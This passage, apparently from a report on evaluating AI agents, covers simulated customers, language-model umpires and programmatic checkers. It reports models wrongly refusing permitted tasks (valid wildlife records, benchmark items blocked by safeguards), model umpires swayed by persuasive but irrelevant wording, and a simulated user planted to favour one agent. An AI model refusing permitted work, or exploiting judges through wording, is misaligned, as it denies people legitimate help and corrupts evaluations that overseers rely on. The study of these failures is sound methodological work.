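- Clarification. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of turns, twice as often as people.
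- Reaction to errors. When the agent opened the wrong booking, one person repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and suggested another way forward.

For each measured habit, the simulator's rate *M* and the people's rate *H* give a similarity score:

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Identical rates would score 100.

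Zhou and colleagues also measured whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with people. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated an expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where n_b is the number of tasks at level *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, and the two *p*'s are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with a simulator, but 80% and 40% with people. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both averages are 60%, yet the ECE is 0.10. The measure therefore catches errors that cancel out in the overall score.

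The last comparison is between the simulators' and people's ratings of the agent, collected in a survey. The *User-Sim Index* is the unweighted average of the four behaviour scores, the rating score and (1 − ECE) × 100. The top row below compares people with other people, and the other rows show a selection of the simulators.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | ECE | Index |
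|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

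DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The index is also a poor guide for an evaluator who mainly wants to predict an agent's success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored among the lowest on the index, but its calibration error was as small as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like a person but predicted success much less accurately. It's worth checking calibration separately, since it makes up only one sixth of the index.

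The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to simulated customers volunteering information and staying patient. GPT-5.1, which they studied in detail, also rated the agent higher than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for human-likeness and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. However, it rated task success slightly lower than people did.

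τ-bench's automatic reward had little to do with what people thought of the service. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that the checker failed to be successes, and 33% of those that it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same whether the agent had passed or failed. Some of the disagreement is to be expected, because customers can't see the database and may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. τ-bench also has known grading faults. But a high score on it is weak evidence that customers would be satisfied.

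The people in this study were role-playing and had none of their own money at stake. The researchers also used a GPT-5 judge to remove conversations in which participants ignored their instructions or answered the survey carelessly. The remaining participants were probably more cooperative than ordinary customers, so the gap between simulators and real customers may be larger than the gap the researchers measured.

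### Which simulator, and which people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen the tasks in training, so it's unclear how much of the nearly nine-point gain over Sonnet 3.7 comes from its being a more capable customer.

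They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in four countries. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 in each group.

| Group | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
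| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two American dialects but not between countries. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers, though both groups drew from the same tasks. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. With simulated customers, the agent's success rate on these tasks was 50%, which was close to its average with Standard American English speakers but overstated how well it served African American Vernacular English speakers.

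Seshadri and colleagues' finding that simulators exaggerate the difficulty of hard tasks is less certain. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. But they had chosen these tasks because the agent failed them in all five runs. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, so the agent would probably have done better with a fresh set of simulated customers too. The comparison between dialects avoids this problem because the selection of tasks was the same for both groups.

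Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than simulated ones. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see many wrong tool calls and too few of the misunderstandings that make conversations with real customers fail.

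Attempts to correct the simulator by rewriting its instructions have had mixed results so far. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to be less polite, which reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

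Another approach is to train a model specifically for the role. Four such models in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general-purpose models, partly because they had trouble following complex instructions. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a newer model, trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour, that improved results on simulation benchmarks.

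### Following instructions and resembling people

A simulator can also fail in a more basic way, by not following its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested how well seven simulators did this on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the simulated customer's instructions into a short list of criteria, 5.7 on average, and later judged whether the customer had met them. The *User Fidelity Score* is the share of conversations in which the customer met every criterion. This measure is strict, since a customer who met each criterion 97% of the time would score only about 84% if slips were independent.

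The scores ranged from 0.599 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.864 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the customer had broken an instruction.

The most common violation was revealing information too early. The instructions told customers to wait until the agent asked, but one opened with its name and phone number. Revealing information early hardly changed the agent's success rate, which was 4.3 points lower on average, and the effect had no consistent direction. But the test was meant to check whether the agent could gather the information, and these customers did part of that work for it. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls when the customer had said too much.

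Other violations are harder for a judge to notice. One simulated customer told the agent it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. Jain and Sandhu compared the customers' tool calls with the required ones and found 54 telecom conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action. In 23 of these, the model judge had passed the customer on every criterion.

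A simulator can get better at following instructions while becoming less human-like, or the reverse. Many real callers give their name and number before anyone asks, which *UserProxyBench* would count as a violation. Real customers also misread instructions and give up early. An evaluator who wants every agent to face the same problem needs a simulated customer that follows the script. Predicting how an agent will do with the public also requires the simulator to make the same mistakes as real customers, about as often.

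### When a cooperative customer changes the ranking

The main argument for simulators is that they save time and money. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so the 375 tasks in *UserProxyBench* would take people about 60 hours. Gemma-31B, the second most faithful simulator on that benchmark, can play all 375 customers for less than $7. Simulators are also available at any hour, which makes it practical to test every new version of an agent. *T1-Bench* (2026), a more recent test of service agents, runs without human involvement.

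Simulated conversations can also be repeated with the same instruction and database, but the simulator's wording varies from run to run, and a company can withdraw the model that plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic had retired it. A simulator with downloadable weights avoids that problem.

A simulator that inflates scores can still rank agents correctly, but it may reverse their order if some agents gain more than others. Suppose agent A asks careful questions and succeeds with 60% of real customers, while agent B asks too few and succeeds with 55%. A simulated customer who volunteers every detail makes A's questions unnecessary. A might then gain 5 points and B 15, which would put B ahead by 70% to 65%. The order reverses whenever B's gain exceeds A's by more than A's lead with real customers.

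If two agents are equally good at questioning and calming customers but differ in how well they apply the refund policy, a cooperative simulator should help both about equally, so it is relatively safe for comparing them. It is a poor choice for comparing two prompts that differ in when the agent asks for clarification, because it removes most of the need to ask.

The studies with people can't show how often rankings change in practice, because each used a single agent. The closest evidence comes from comparisons between simulators. In *MIMESIS*, agents trained with the new simulator beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of the nine other user models. The ranking stayed the same whichever model played the customer, but all nine models might be more patient than real customers.

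In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated user to excuse one agent's errors and accept its imperfect work, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. They also planted nine other faults, such as changing the user's goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks on simulators each detected five or six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism. In this experiment the ranking came from the simulated user's reactions, so a biased user affected it directly. Where a checker grades the final database, as in *τ-bench*, a biased user can affect the result only through what it tells the agent and when it ends the conversation.

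The same researchers compared six simulators using 351 sessions in which real people worked with agents on websites, games and other projects. The simulator that behaved most like the real users was not the one that best reproduced their ranking of the agents. An evaluator who cares about the ranking should therefore test directly whether a simulator reproduces it.

### Checking a simulator

The easiest check is to rerun all the agents with customers played by models from two or three different companies, and report the ranking under each model. If two agents change places, the data don't support ranking one above the other. If the order holds, the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one model, but it may still depend on something all the models share, such as politeness.

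Evaluators should next audit the simulator's errors. They should read a sample of successful runs as well as failures, because a simulated customer who reveals too much often lets the agent pass. If the simulated customers have tools, a program can compare what they claimed to do with what they did. Deleting faulty runs can bias the result if one agent's confusing questions cause more customer mistakes, so it's better to publish the scores with and without those runs. Evaluators can also plant a fault, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues did, to see whether they find it in the audit.

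Neither check can replace a comparison with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones, then reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. The number of conversations needed depends on the question. If an agent succeeds with about 64% of people, its success rate in 50 conversations has a standard error of 6.8 points, so that sample is just large enough to detect an inflation of 14 points, like the largest in their study. Confirming that one agent is 5 points better than another would take about 740 conversations with each, or somewhat fewer if both agents face the same tasks. An evaluator who can't run that many can still use the small sample to check for inflation, and report agents with close scores as tied.

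## Language models that decide what happens next

A simulated customer mostly has to talk, whereas an umpire has to decide what happens when an agent does something the environment's author didn't anticipate, such as lending its spare fridge to the bakery next door. Some evaluators give this job to a language model. Armies faced the same problem with unanticipated moves in their wargames two centuries ago.

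### Rigid rules and free judgement

In the early nineteenth century a Prussian lieutenant, von Reisswitz, presented a training game called Kriegsspiel to the army's chief of staff. Its rules were so burdensome that other officers developed "Free Kriegsspiel", in which a director decided the outcome of each move from experience instead of charts and tables. According to an article in War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, players of the free version complained that nobody present knew how to run it properly.

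Players can check a doubtful ruling against rigid rules, but those rules cover only the moves that their author foresaw. The quality of a free game depends on its umpire. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) recounts how two divisions of RAND, an American research institute, built rival versions of a "Cold War Game" in the 1950s, one rigid and one free. Computers later took over rigid games, but people kept running free games because no program could read an arbitrary plan and write a sensible account of its results.

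The players' freedom can vary independently of the umpire's. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and classifies games by how much creativity they allow players, how much they allow umpires, and how much novelty they offer observers. Combining high or low creativity for players with high or low creativity for umpires gives four kinds of game, shown here with versions of the corner shop.

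| | Umpire applies written rules | Umpire uses judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks from listed moves | The agent sets prices, and a formula calculates sales | The agent sets prices, and a retired shopkeeper decides how the street responds |
| Player may propose anything | The agent emails any request to a supplier, and code grants only discounts under 10% | The agent emails any request, and a model decides what the supplier does |

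The bottom left cell can look more open than it is. The agent can write anything, but most of what it writes has no effect. The board game Diplomacy is similar, since players negotiate freely but can make only a few kinds of move.

### A turn in Snow Globe

Snow Globe, released by Hogan and Brennen in 2024, is an early system for running free games with language models. One of its example games is a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both want the same province. A model plays each country's leader, and another model, called the control, is the umpire.

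1. The software collects the *history*, an ordered list of text entries that records everything so far and who contributed it.
2. It sends each player the history and a persona, which is a short description of the player's goals, and asks what action the player takes. Neither player sees the other's plan.
3. In some games, the software also adds an *inject*, a development that someone wrote in advance. Snow Globe's other example, an exercise about an AI system that goes wrong, consists of one inject after another, with a player's response to each.
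4. The control reads the plans and writes a narrative of what happens over the next month or year. Its prompt includes the sentence "Include unexpected consequences", so that riots and other events that no leader ordered can occur.
5. The software adds the narrative to the history, and the next turn starts from there.

An inject is a scripted event that happens regardless of what the player does, whereas a ruling depends on the player's plans. The crisis game uses rulings and the AI exercise uses injects, but a designer could use both.

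Snow Globe's environment consists entirely of the written history. There is no separate table of troops or money, so a quantity has a definite value only if it appears in that history. If the control writes that Crimsonia suffered "heavy losses", it has to invent the number of remaining tanks when a later plan depends on that number. This would make a score hard to defend, though it may not matter to people who want to explore how a crisis could unfold.

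Hogan and Brennen played the crisis 20 times with each of three combinations of personas. War broke out once when both leaders wanted peace above all, four times when only Crimsonia's leader was willing to start a war, and 14 times when both leaders accepted war as a means. The difference between one and four could easily be luck, but the jump to 14 could not. Hogan and Brennen warn against relying heavily on the raw frequencies. Repeating the game shows how much the umpire's rulings vary, but if the model is wrong about how wars start, the same error would affect all 20 games.

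The control's most common faults were repeating itself from turn to turn and inventing plans that the players had never proposed. In an evaluation, an invented plan would give an agent credit or blame for something it didn't do. But Hogan and Brennen wouldn't want a model that never invents anything, because an umpire has to make up consequences that aren't in its input.

### Officers who keep the big decisions

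The US Army War College gives its model less power. In Pacific Strategy, an exercise described in the War Room article, teams of students plan for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The three-day game starts with turns that cover months and ends with 72 simulated hours of intense fighting. Each turn, a team briefs the instructors for half an hour and hands in a written plan, usually five to ten pages long.

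The instructors discuss the main results among themselves, then upload both plans to a language model that already has the scenario book and course material. The model looks for points where the plans collide, recommends an outcome, and writes a timeline of events and an intelligence report for the students. When the plans led to large-scale combat, the instructors decided who won, and the model worked out the damage. In one report, it put the losses of two amphibious brigades at about 70%.

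In practice, this division of labour was less strict. In the first trial, the instructors gave the model no criteria for its recommendations, so it chose its own. It compared the plans on how they balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they used alliances. These criteria roughly matched the curriculum, but another model might have chosen different ones. The instructors also had to correct invented details, and they sometimes changed outcomes so that students would face a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is reasonable in teaching, but in an evaluation, changing outcomes for one agent and not another would invalidate the comparison.

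The article calls the results "universally positive", but its authors work at the college, and nobody measured whether the rulings were realistic. Its most useful advice for evaluators is to settle factual figures in advance, because questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours kept coming up. In the shop, delivery times, rent and the size of the fridge should be settled the same way, so that an umpire doesn't have to guess them.

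NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports a trial in which models ran a whole wargame alone. The story stayed coherent, but the models made critical procedural errors. They followed the rules significantly better once staff supplied the rules in a structured format, although the centre gives no figures.

### Persuading the umpire

An umpire reads the agent's description of its actions, and a skilful description can sway the ruling. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*. In Call of Cthulhu, a tabletop role-playing game, players say in ordinary language what their characters do. The person running the game calls for a dice roll if the action is risky and failure would matter.

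The study tests only that decision. Each of 22 models received the facts of a scene, a player's statement, and an instruction to go by the facts, and had to decide whether the action needed a roll. Three language models wrote the 5,376 cases, and experienced players checked them. Each scene had four versions of the player's statement: a plain one, one that claimed expertise, one that gave a plausible but irrelevant reason why the action would work, and one that played down the risk.

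With plain wording, the models waived 3.6% of the required rolls on average. Playing down the risk raised this to 6.8%, claiming expertise to 9.6%, and giving the irrelevant reason to 17.1%. GPT-5.4 was the worst affected, going from 8.3% with plain wording to 43.1% with the irrelevant reason. The newer GPT-5.5 went from 2.7% to 19.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.9% to 9.4%. The two models built for extended reasoning did no better than the others.

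Almost all the errors were lenient. The models waived 9.3% of required rolls across the four wordings but demanded a roll in only 0.08% of the cases that needed none. But those cases were all routine actions without risk, so they were a poor test of whether an umpire is too strict. The rates also depend heavily on which model wrote the statements. Models failed on 17.0% of the cases that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and 2.1% of those that GPT-5.4 wrote, partly because Gemini's scenes were harder even in plain wording.

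If an agent takes 30 risky actions during a run, then at the average rates it would get about one undeserved success if it stated its plans plainly and about five if it always added a reason why they would work. Whether this matters depends on what the umpire is deciding. A persuasive email should help win over a supplier, but persuasive wording shouldn't affect physical events such as milk spoiling.

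### Keeping track of what changed

After deciding what happens, the umpire has to record it. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 actions in 167 simulated software systems, such as a fund manager's records or a property's booking calendar. Each model received the system's complete state before the action, the agent's tool call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and list every change to the state. Liu and colleagues ran the real code to get the correct answers. Because the models had the code, they only had to apply existing rules, which should be easier than ruling on a move that no rule covers.

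The table shows how often each model got the entire new state right, grouped by how many changes the action caused. The last column shows how often the reply to the agent was right when something had to change. The models answered without extended reasoning, except in the column marked "reasoning".

| Model | No change | 1–2 changes | 3–6 changes | 7–12 changes | All changing cases | All changing cases, reasoning | Correct reply, changing cases |
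|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17.0% | 24% | 23.0% | 24.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 22.7% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 22.7% | 24.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12.0% | 16% | 17.3% | 19.7% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16.0% | 22% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 21.3% |
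| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14.0% | 28% | 21.3% | 22.0% | 81.7% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are weak evidence of skill, because an umpire that always ruled "nothing changes" would score 100% there and 25% on the benchmark as a whole. The seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3% overall. Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the cases where something changes, but it changed the other models' scores by less than 2.5 points.

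DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best of the 22 umpires in Call of Cthulhu and is the worst of the seven here. GPT-5.4 was the easiest to persuade, yet it is among the better models at updating a state. An evaluator choosing an umpire needs to test both how well a model resists persuasion and how well it updates a state.

Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because one wrong field fails the whole case. In one case, a tool had to change five fields after a user entered a one-time password. Qwen3.5 identified all five but failed because its guess for a timestamp was about 34 seconds off. No model could have known when the code would run. Such fields appear in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they can't explain most of them. Formatting affects the figures for replies more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 often returned the right message without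 the structure around it, which is the main reason for their low scores in the last column.

The number of changes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar causes ten changes but requires only one idea, which helps explain why several models did better on 7–12 changes than on 3–6. Some of these groups also contain very few cases. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second set with 100 cases for each number of changes from zero to twelve. The models got 53% to 81% of states right with one change, 22% to 39% with two, and 1% to 6% with five. Accuracy rose again to 6% to 24% with seven changes.

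Some of the mistakes would matter under any scoring method. When asked to add three valid wildlife observations to a database, four models refused, three of them because they wrongly judged latitudes to be invalid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a request to complete a task, saying it was already complete, although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress. Models were especially prone to leaving out new records. In failed cases with three or more changes, including at least one new item, they omitted new items 68% to 79% of the time.

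### When the state is buried in the history

Liu and colleagues gave the model the current state each time, but an umpire like Snow Globe's has only the history and must work out the state from it. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models under this harder condition. Each of its 1,632 tasks consists of a record of earlier actions and the environment's responses, followed by one more action, and the model must predict the response to that action. The correct responses came from executing the action. A program graded the predictions where it could, and a model judged the rest.

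GPT-6 Astra passed 49.6% of the tasks, followed by Grok 4.6 with 28.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 26.4%. Claude refused 675 tasks, mostly because of safeguards against cyber misuse. It passed about 45% of the others, which may have been easier. There were 631 tasks that no model solved.

When the action changed nothing, average success was 43.5%. This is far below the near-perfect scores in *EnvSimBench* because here the model had to reproduce what the environment would return, not just report an empty list of changes. Success was about 27% when the action changed only things named in it. It fell to 5.1% when the action also changed things it didn't name, such as the permissions of everyone in a group whose role has changed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 34.3% of these tasks.

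The 5.1% figure combines several kinds of difficulty. Nearly all the tasks behind it are long artificial audits, and a single wrong value fails an entire audit. Models also did worse when the deciding event was more than 40 turns back, but the gap disappeared when Saban and colleagues compared near and far versions made from the same template. The scores therefore show which types of task are hard, but not that distance or breadth makes them hard. Saban and colleagues work for Patronus AI, which sells simulated environments and whose own model came second to last.

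One of the audits contains an example of such an error. The right answer depended on a number that the environment had changed 49 times over 720 turns and never displayed. GPT-6 Astra worked out that it was 89, but Grok 4.6 arrived at 262. Grok then correctly calculated the voting weights for 262, derived the status that 262 implied, and denied a request that it should have allowed. Someone who checked only the last few steps would have found no mistake.

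### How a wrong state spreads

The umpire can make such an error at each of the many updates in a run. If it updates the state correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of thirty correct updates in a row is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. At 90% accuracy, the chance is 4%.

The umpire often replies correctly even when it updates the state wrongly. In *EnvSimBench*, when an action should have changed five fields, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the correct reply in 73% to 90% of the cases in which they got the state wrong. Suppose the agent in the shop orders $200 of crisps. The umpire replies that the crisps have arrived and adds them to the shelves, but doesn't deduct the $200 from the bank balance. The reply is accurate about the delivery, so the agent has no reason to look for an error.

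The effect of the extra $200 on the final score depends on how the agent uses it. If the agent leaves it in the bank, the score is $200 too high. If the agent is short of cash and reinvests everything each week in goods that it sells at a 30% markup, the $200 grows to $571 in four weeks, so the same mistake raises some agents' scores more than others'. Other errors matter less over time. A wrong forecast for Tuesday's weather hardly matters by Friday, unless the agent ordered a lot of ice cream because of it.

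An agent that checks its balance might discover the surplus. A careful one would then spend effort trying to explain the umpire's error, or might conclude that the shop isn't real. Neither benchmark measures how errors accumulate, because each test case covers a single step from a correct history. An evaluator could measure this by running the model umpire alongside real code for a month, using only actions that the code covers, and comparing the two states every evening.

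### Having a model write the simulator

The same weakness affects evaluations in which a model simulates the agent's tools. In ToolEmu, an early example, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) had a language model emulate a sandbox to test agents for risky behaviour. Evaluators then don't have to build each tool, but the model has to keep a simulated mailbox or bank account consistent from one call to the next.

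A newer approach uses the model once, before the test, to write ordinary code. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for workplace and social apps, which are hard to use in a public test because they require real accounts. They sent valid and deliberately invalid requests to the real apps, recorded the responses, and had a model write a Python program that behaved the same way. During the test, that program responds to the agent and stores the state.

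Wang and colleagues tested the simulator on 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace app, half of which had succeeded. It agreed with the real app on whether to accept the call in 47 cases (94%). A simulator built from the documentation alone was right in 58% of cases and rejected 13 of the 25 calls that had succeeded. The test covers only one app and one call at a time. A bug in such code stays the same in every run, and someone can find and fix it, but the agent can again do only what the tools allow.

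### One offer, three umpires

An unusual move in the corner shop illustrates how the choice of umpire changes a test. On day 12, the agent is low on cash. It emails the dairy to ask for $600 of stock that day, with payment in 60 days, and in return offers to give the dairy's new yoghurt the front window for a month.

With a *fixed rule table*, the code recognises orders, payments and requests for a discount. The offer is none of these, so the dairy sends its standard refusal. Every agent that tries something similar gets the same answer, and the evaluator can identify the rule that produced it. But an agent that is good at making deals scores no better than one that never makes an offer.

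With a *free ruling*, a model reads the history and the email and decides what happens. It might decide that the dairy agrees, delivers that afternoon and provides a free branded fridge. The model then has to add the stock, the fridge, the promised window and a debt of $600. Models in *EnvSimBench* tended to omit new records like the debt, and without it the shop never has to pay for the milk. In the next run, the dairy may refuse the same offer.

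In a third design, the model proposes outcomes ranging from worst to best for the agent and gives each a probability, and code does the rest.

| Outcome | Probability | Change to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and wants payment in advance from now on | 5% | New payment terms |
| Refuses | 35% | None |
| Agrees, with payment in 14 days | 45% | $600 of stock, $600 debt due on day 26, window reserved |
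| Agrees, with payment in 60 days | 15% | $600 of stock, $600 debt due on day 72, window reserved |

The code checks that the probabilities add up to 100% and that it can carry out each change. It then draws a number between 0 and 1. The first outcome covers numbers up to 0.05, the second those up to 0.40, the third those up to 0.85, and the last the rest. A draw of 0.52 therefore selects the third outcome, which gives the shop 14 days. The code makes all three changes together, and a model then writes the dairy's email with the new terms in its prompt. Call of Cthulhu works in much the same way. The person running the game decides that an action is risky, and a dice roll determines whether it succeeds.

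If the code calculates the draw from the seed, the supplier's name and the day, two agents that approach the dairy on the same day get the same number. Listing the outcomes from worst to best makes a high number good luck for both, even if the quality of their offers gives them different odds.

| | Fixed rule table | Free ruling | Outcomes with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Moves the author foresaw | Anything the agent can describe | Anything whose effects the code can store |
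| Repeatability | Identical every time | Varies between runs | Identical if the evaluator saves the odds and the seed |
| Bias | The author's assumptions, the same for every agent | The model's assumptions, leniency and weakness for good wording | The same as for a free ruling, but visible in the odds |
| Audit | Read the rule | Read the narrative, or repeat the ruling many times | Read the odds, the draw and the change |

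The third design seems best for most open-ended tests, mainly because its biases are easier to find. Suppose a plain email has a 15% chance of getting the full 60 days, and a version with an irrelevant argument has a 35% chance. With stated odds, the evaluator can ask the model for its odds on each email and compare them, averaging a few lists if the odds fluctuate. With free rulings, the evaluator would need about 35 rulings per email before the difference reached two standard errors.

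The odds are still a model's guesses. Nobody knows what share of dairies would accept this offer, and a lenient model will produce lenient odds. Evaluators can ask several shop owners to set odds for a sample of offers and compare them with the model's. They can also have a second model restate each action in plain words before it goes to the umpire. The results from Call of Cthulhu suggest that this would help with physical actions, although Chen and colleagues didn't test it. In a negotiation, it could remove wording that should affect the outcome.

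An unusual outcome can also make the score wrong. If the dairy grants 60 days, the bill falls due after the thirty-day run ends. The vending-machine tests score an agent by its cash and stock and don't subtract debts, so the unpaid bill would raise the shop's score by $600. Whenever an umpire can create a new kind of obligation, someone has to check that the score counts it.

An evaluator can also measure how much of a score depends on the umpire by repeating the runs with every unusual request refused and comparing the averages. If an agent averages $3,000 with the umpire and $1,200 without it, $1,800 of its result depends on a model's judgment of what other people would have agreed to.

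## Grading by program

A checker is a program that applies fixed rules to the record of a run. It is the cheapest grader, costing almost nothing to run, and it normally gives the same verdict each time it grades the same record. However, it tests only what its author thought to include in the rules.

### What a checker can inspect

Suppose the owner of the corner shop asks the agent to order 40 litres of milk for delivery by Friday and to tell Sam, the assistant, by email when it will arrive. A checker could look at the *final state* of the order book and Sam's inbox. The agent passes however it reaches the right state, so it may try three suppliers before finding one that can deliver in time. But it would also pass if it ordered 400 litres and cancelled before placing the right order, as long as the cancellation left no trace in the data.

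The reliability of a final-state check also depends on how much of the state it covers. If it looks only for the milk, it will miss an agent that also cancelled the bread. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend checking the parts of the state that should stay the same as well as those that should change, and accepting every state that a successful agent could reach. It's hard to do both, because with each extra field checked, a harmless difference, such as a reminder in the calendar, is more likely to fail a good run.

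A checker can also compare the agent's individual actions with a list of correct ones. Meta's engineers chose this method for *ARE* because it distinguishes an agent that puts an event in the wrong place and then corrects it from one that gets it right the first time. The difference matters most when a mistake is hard to undo, such as sending an email to the wrong person. But a list of correct actions rules out other good solutions.

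If the agent produces something that runs, the checker can *test the product*. SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that developers reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task has two sets of tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second passes before and after a correct fix, so it catches a fix that breaks something else. Such tests can accept code that looks nothing like the original fix, but they check the code only on the inputs they include. KernelBench, for example, tests code for graphics chips on arrays of random numbers, but always with the same array shapes and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

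### Partial credit and penalties

A long task with a single pass or fail gives the same score to an agent that stopped at the last step and one that never started. Evaluators can give partial credit for intermediate goals and subtract points for forbidden side effects:

S = Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ,

where mᵢ is 1 if the agent reached goal *i* and 0 otherwise, vⱼ is 1 if it caused side effect *j*, and wᵢ and pⱼ are the points for each. Froger and colleagues mention an earlier test, ToolSandbox, that calls the goals "milestones" and the forbidden outcomes "minefields". The ARE platform can check either kind during a run. For example, it can end the run if the agent hasn't booked a ride within 30 seconds of the request.

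The size of a penalty can change what the score rewards. Suppose the milk task gives 20 points for finding a supplier, 50 for placing the order and 30 for keeping Sam informed, and subtracts 40 for cancelling another order. The fridge turns out to be full. An agent that cancels the bread order gets 20 + 50 + 30 − 40 = 60 points, while one that stops and tells Sam gets 50. With any penalty below 50 points, the forbidden action scores higher than stopping. If a side effect is unacceptable, it's simpler to give the whole run a zero.

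Goals are also written for a particular route through the task. An agent that already knows which supplier delivers on Thursdays may skip the search and lose points for it. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that the route matters in fields such as medicine and law, because an agent can reach a correct answer even when it skips a required check. They wrote weighted checklists of required steps for 20 research questions. A language model graded the agents against the checklists because the questions were too complex for a program to grade.

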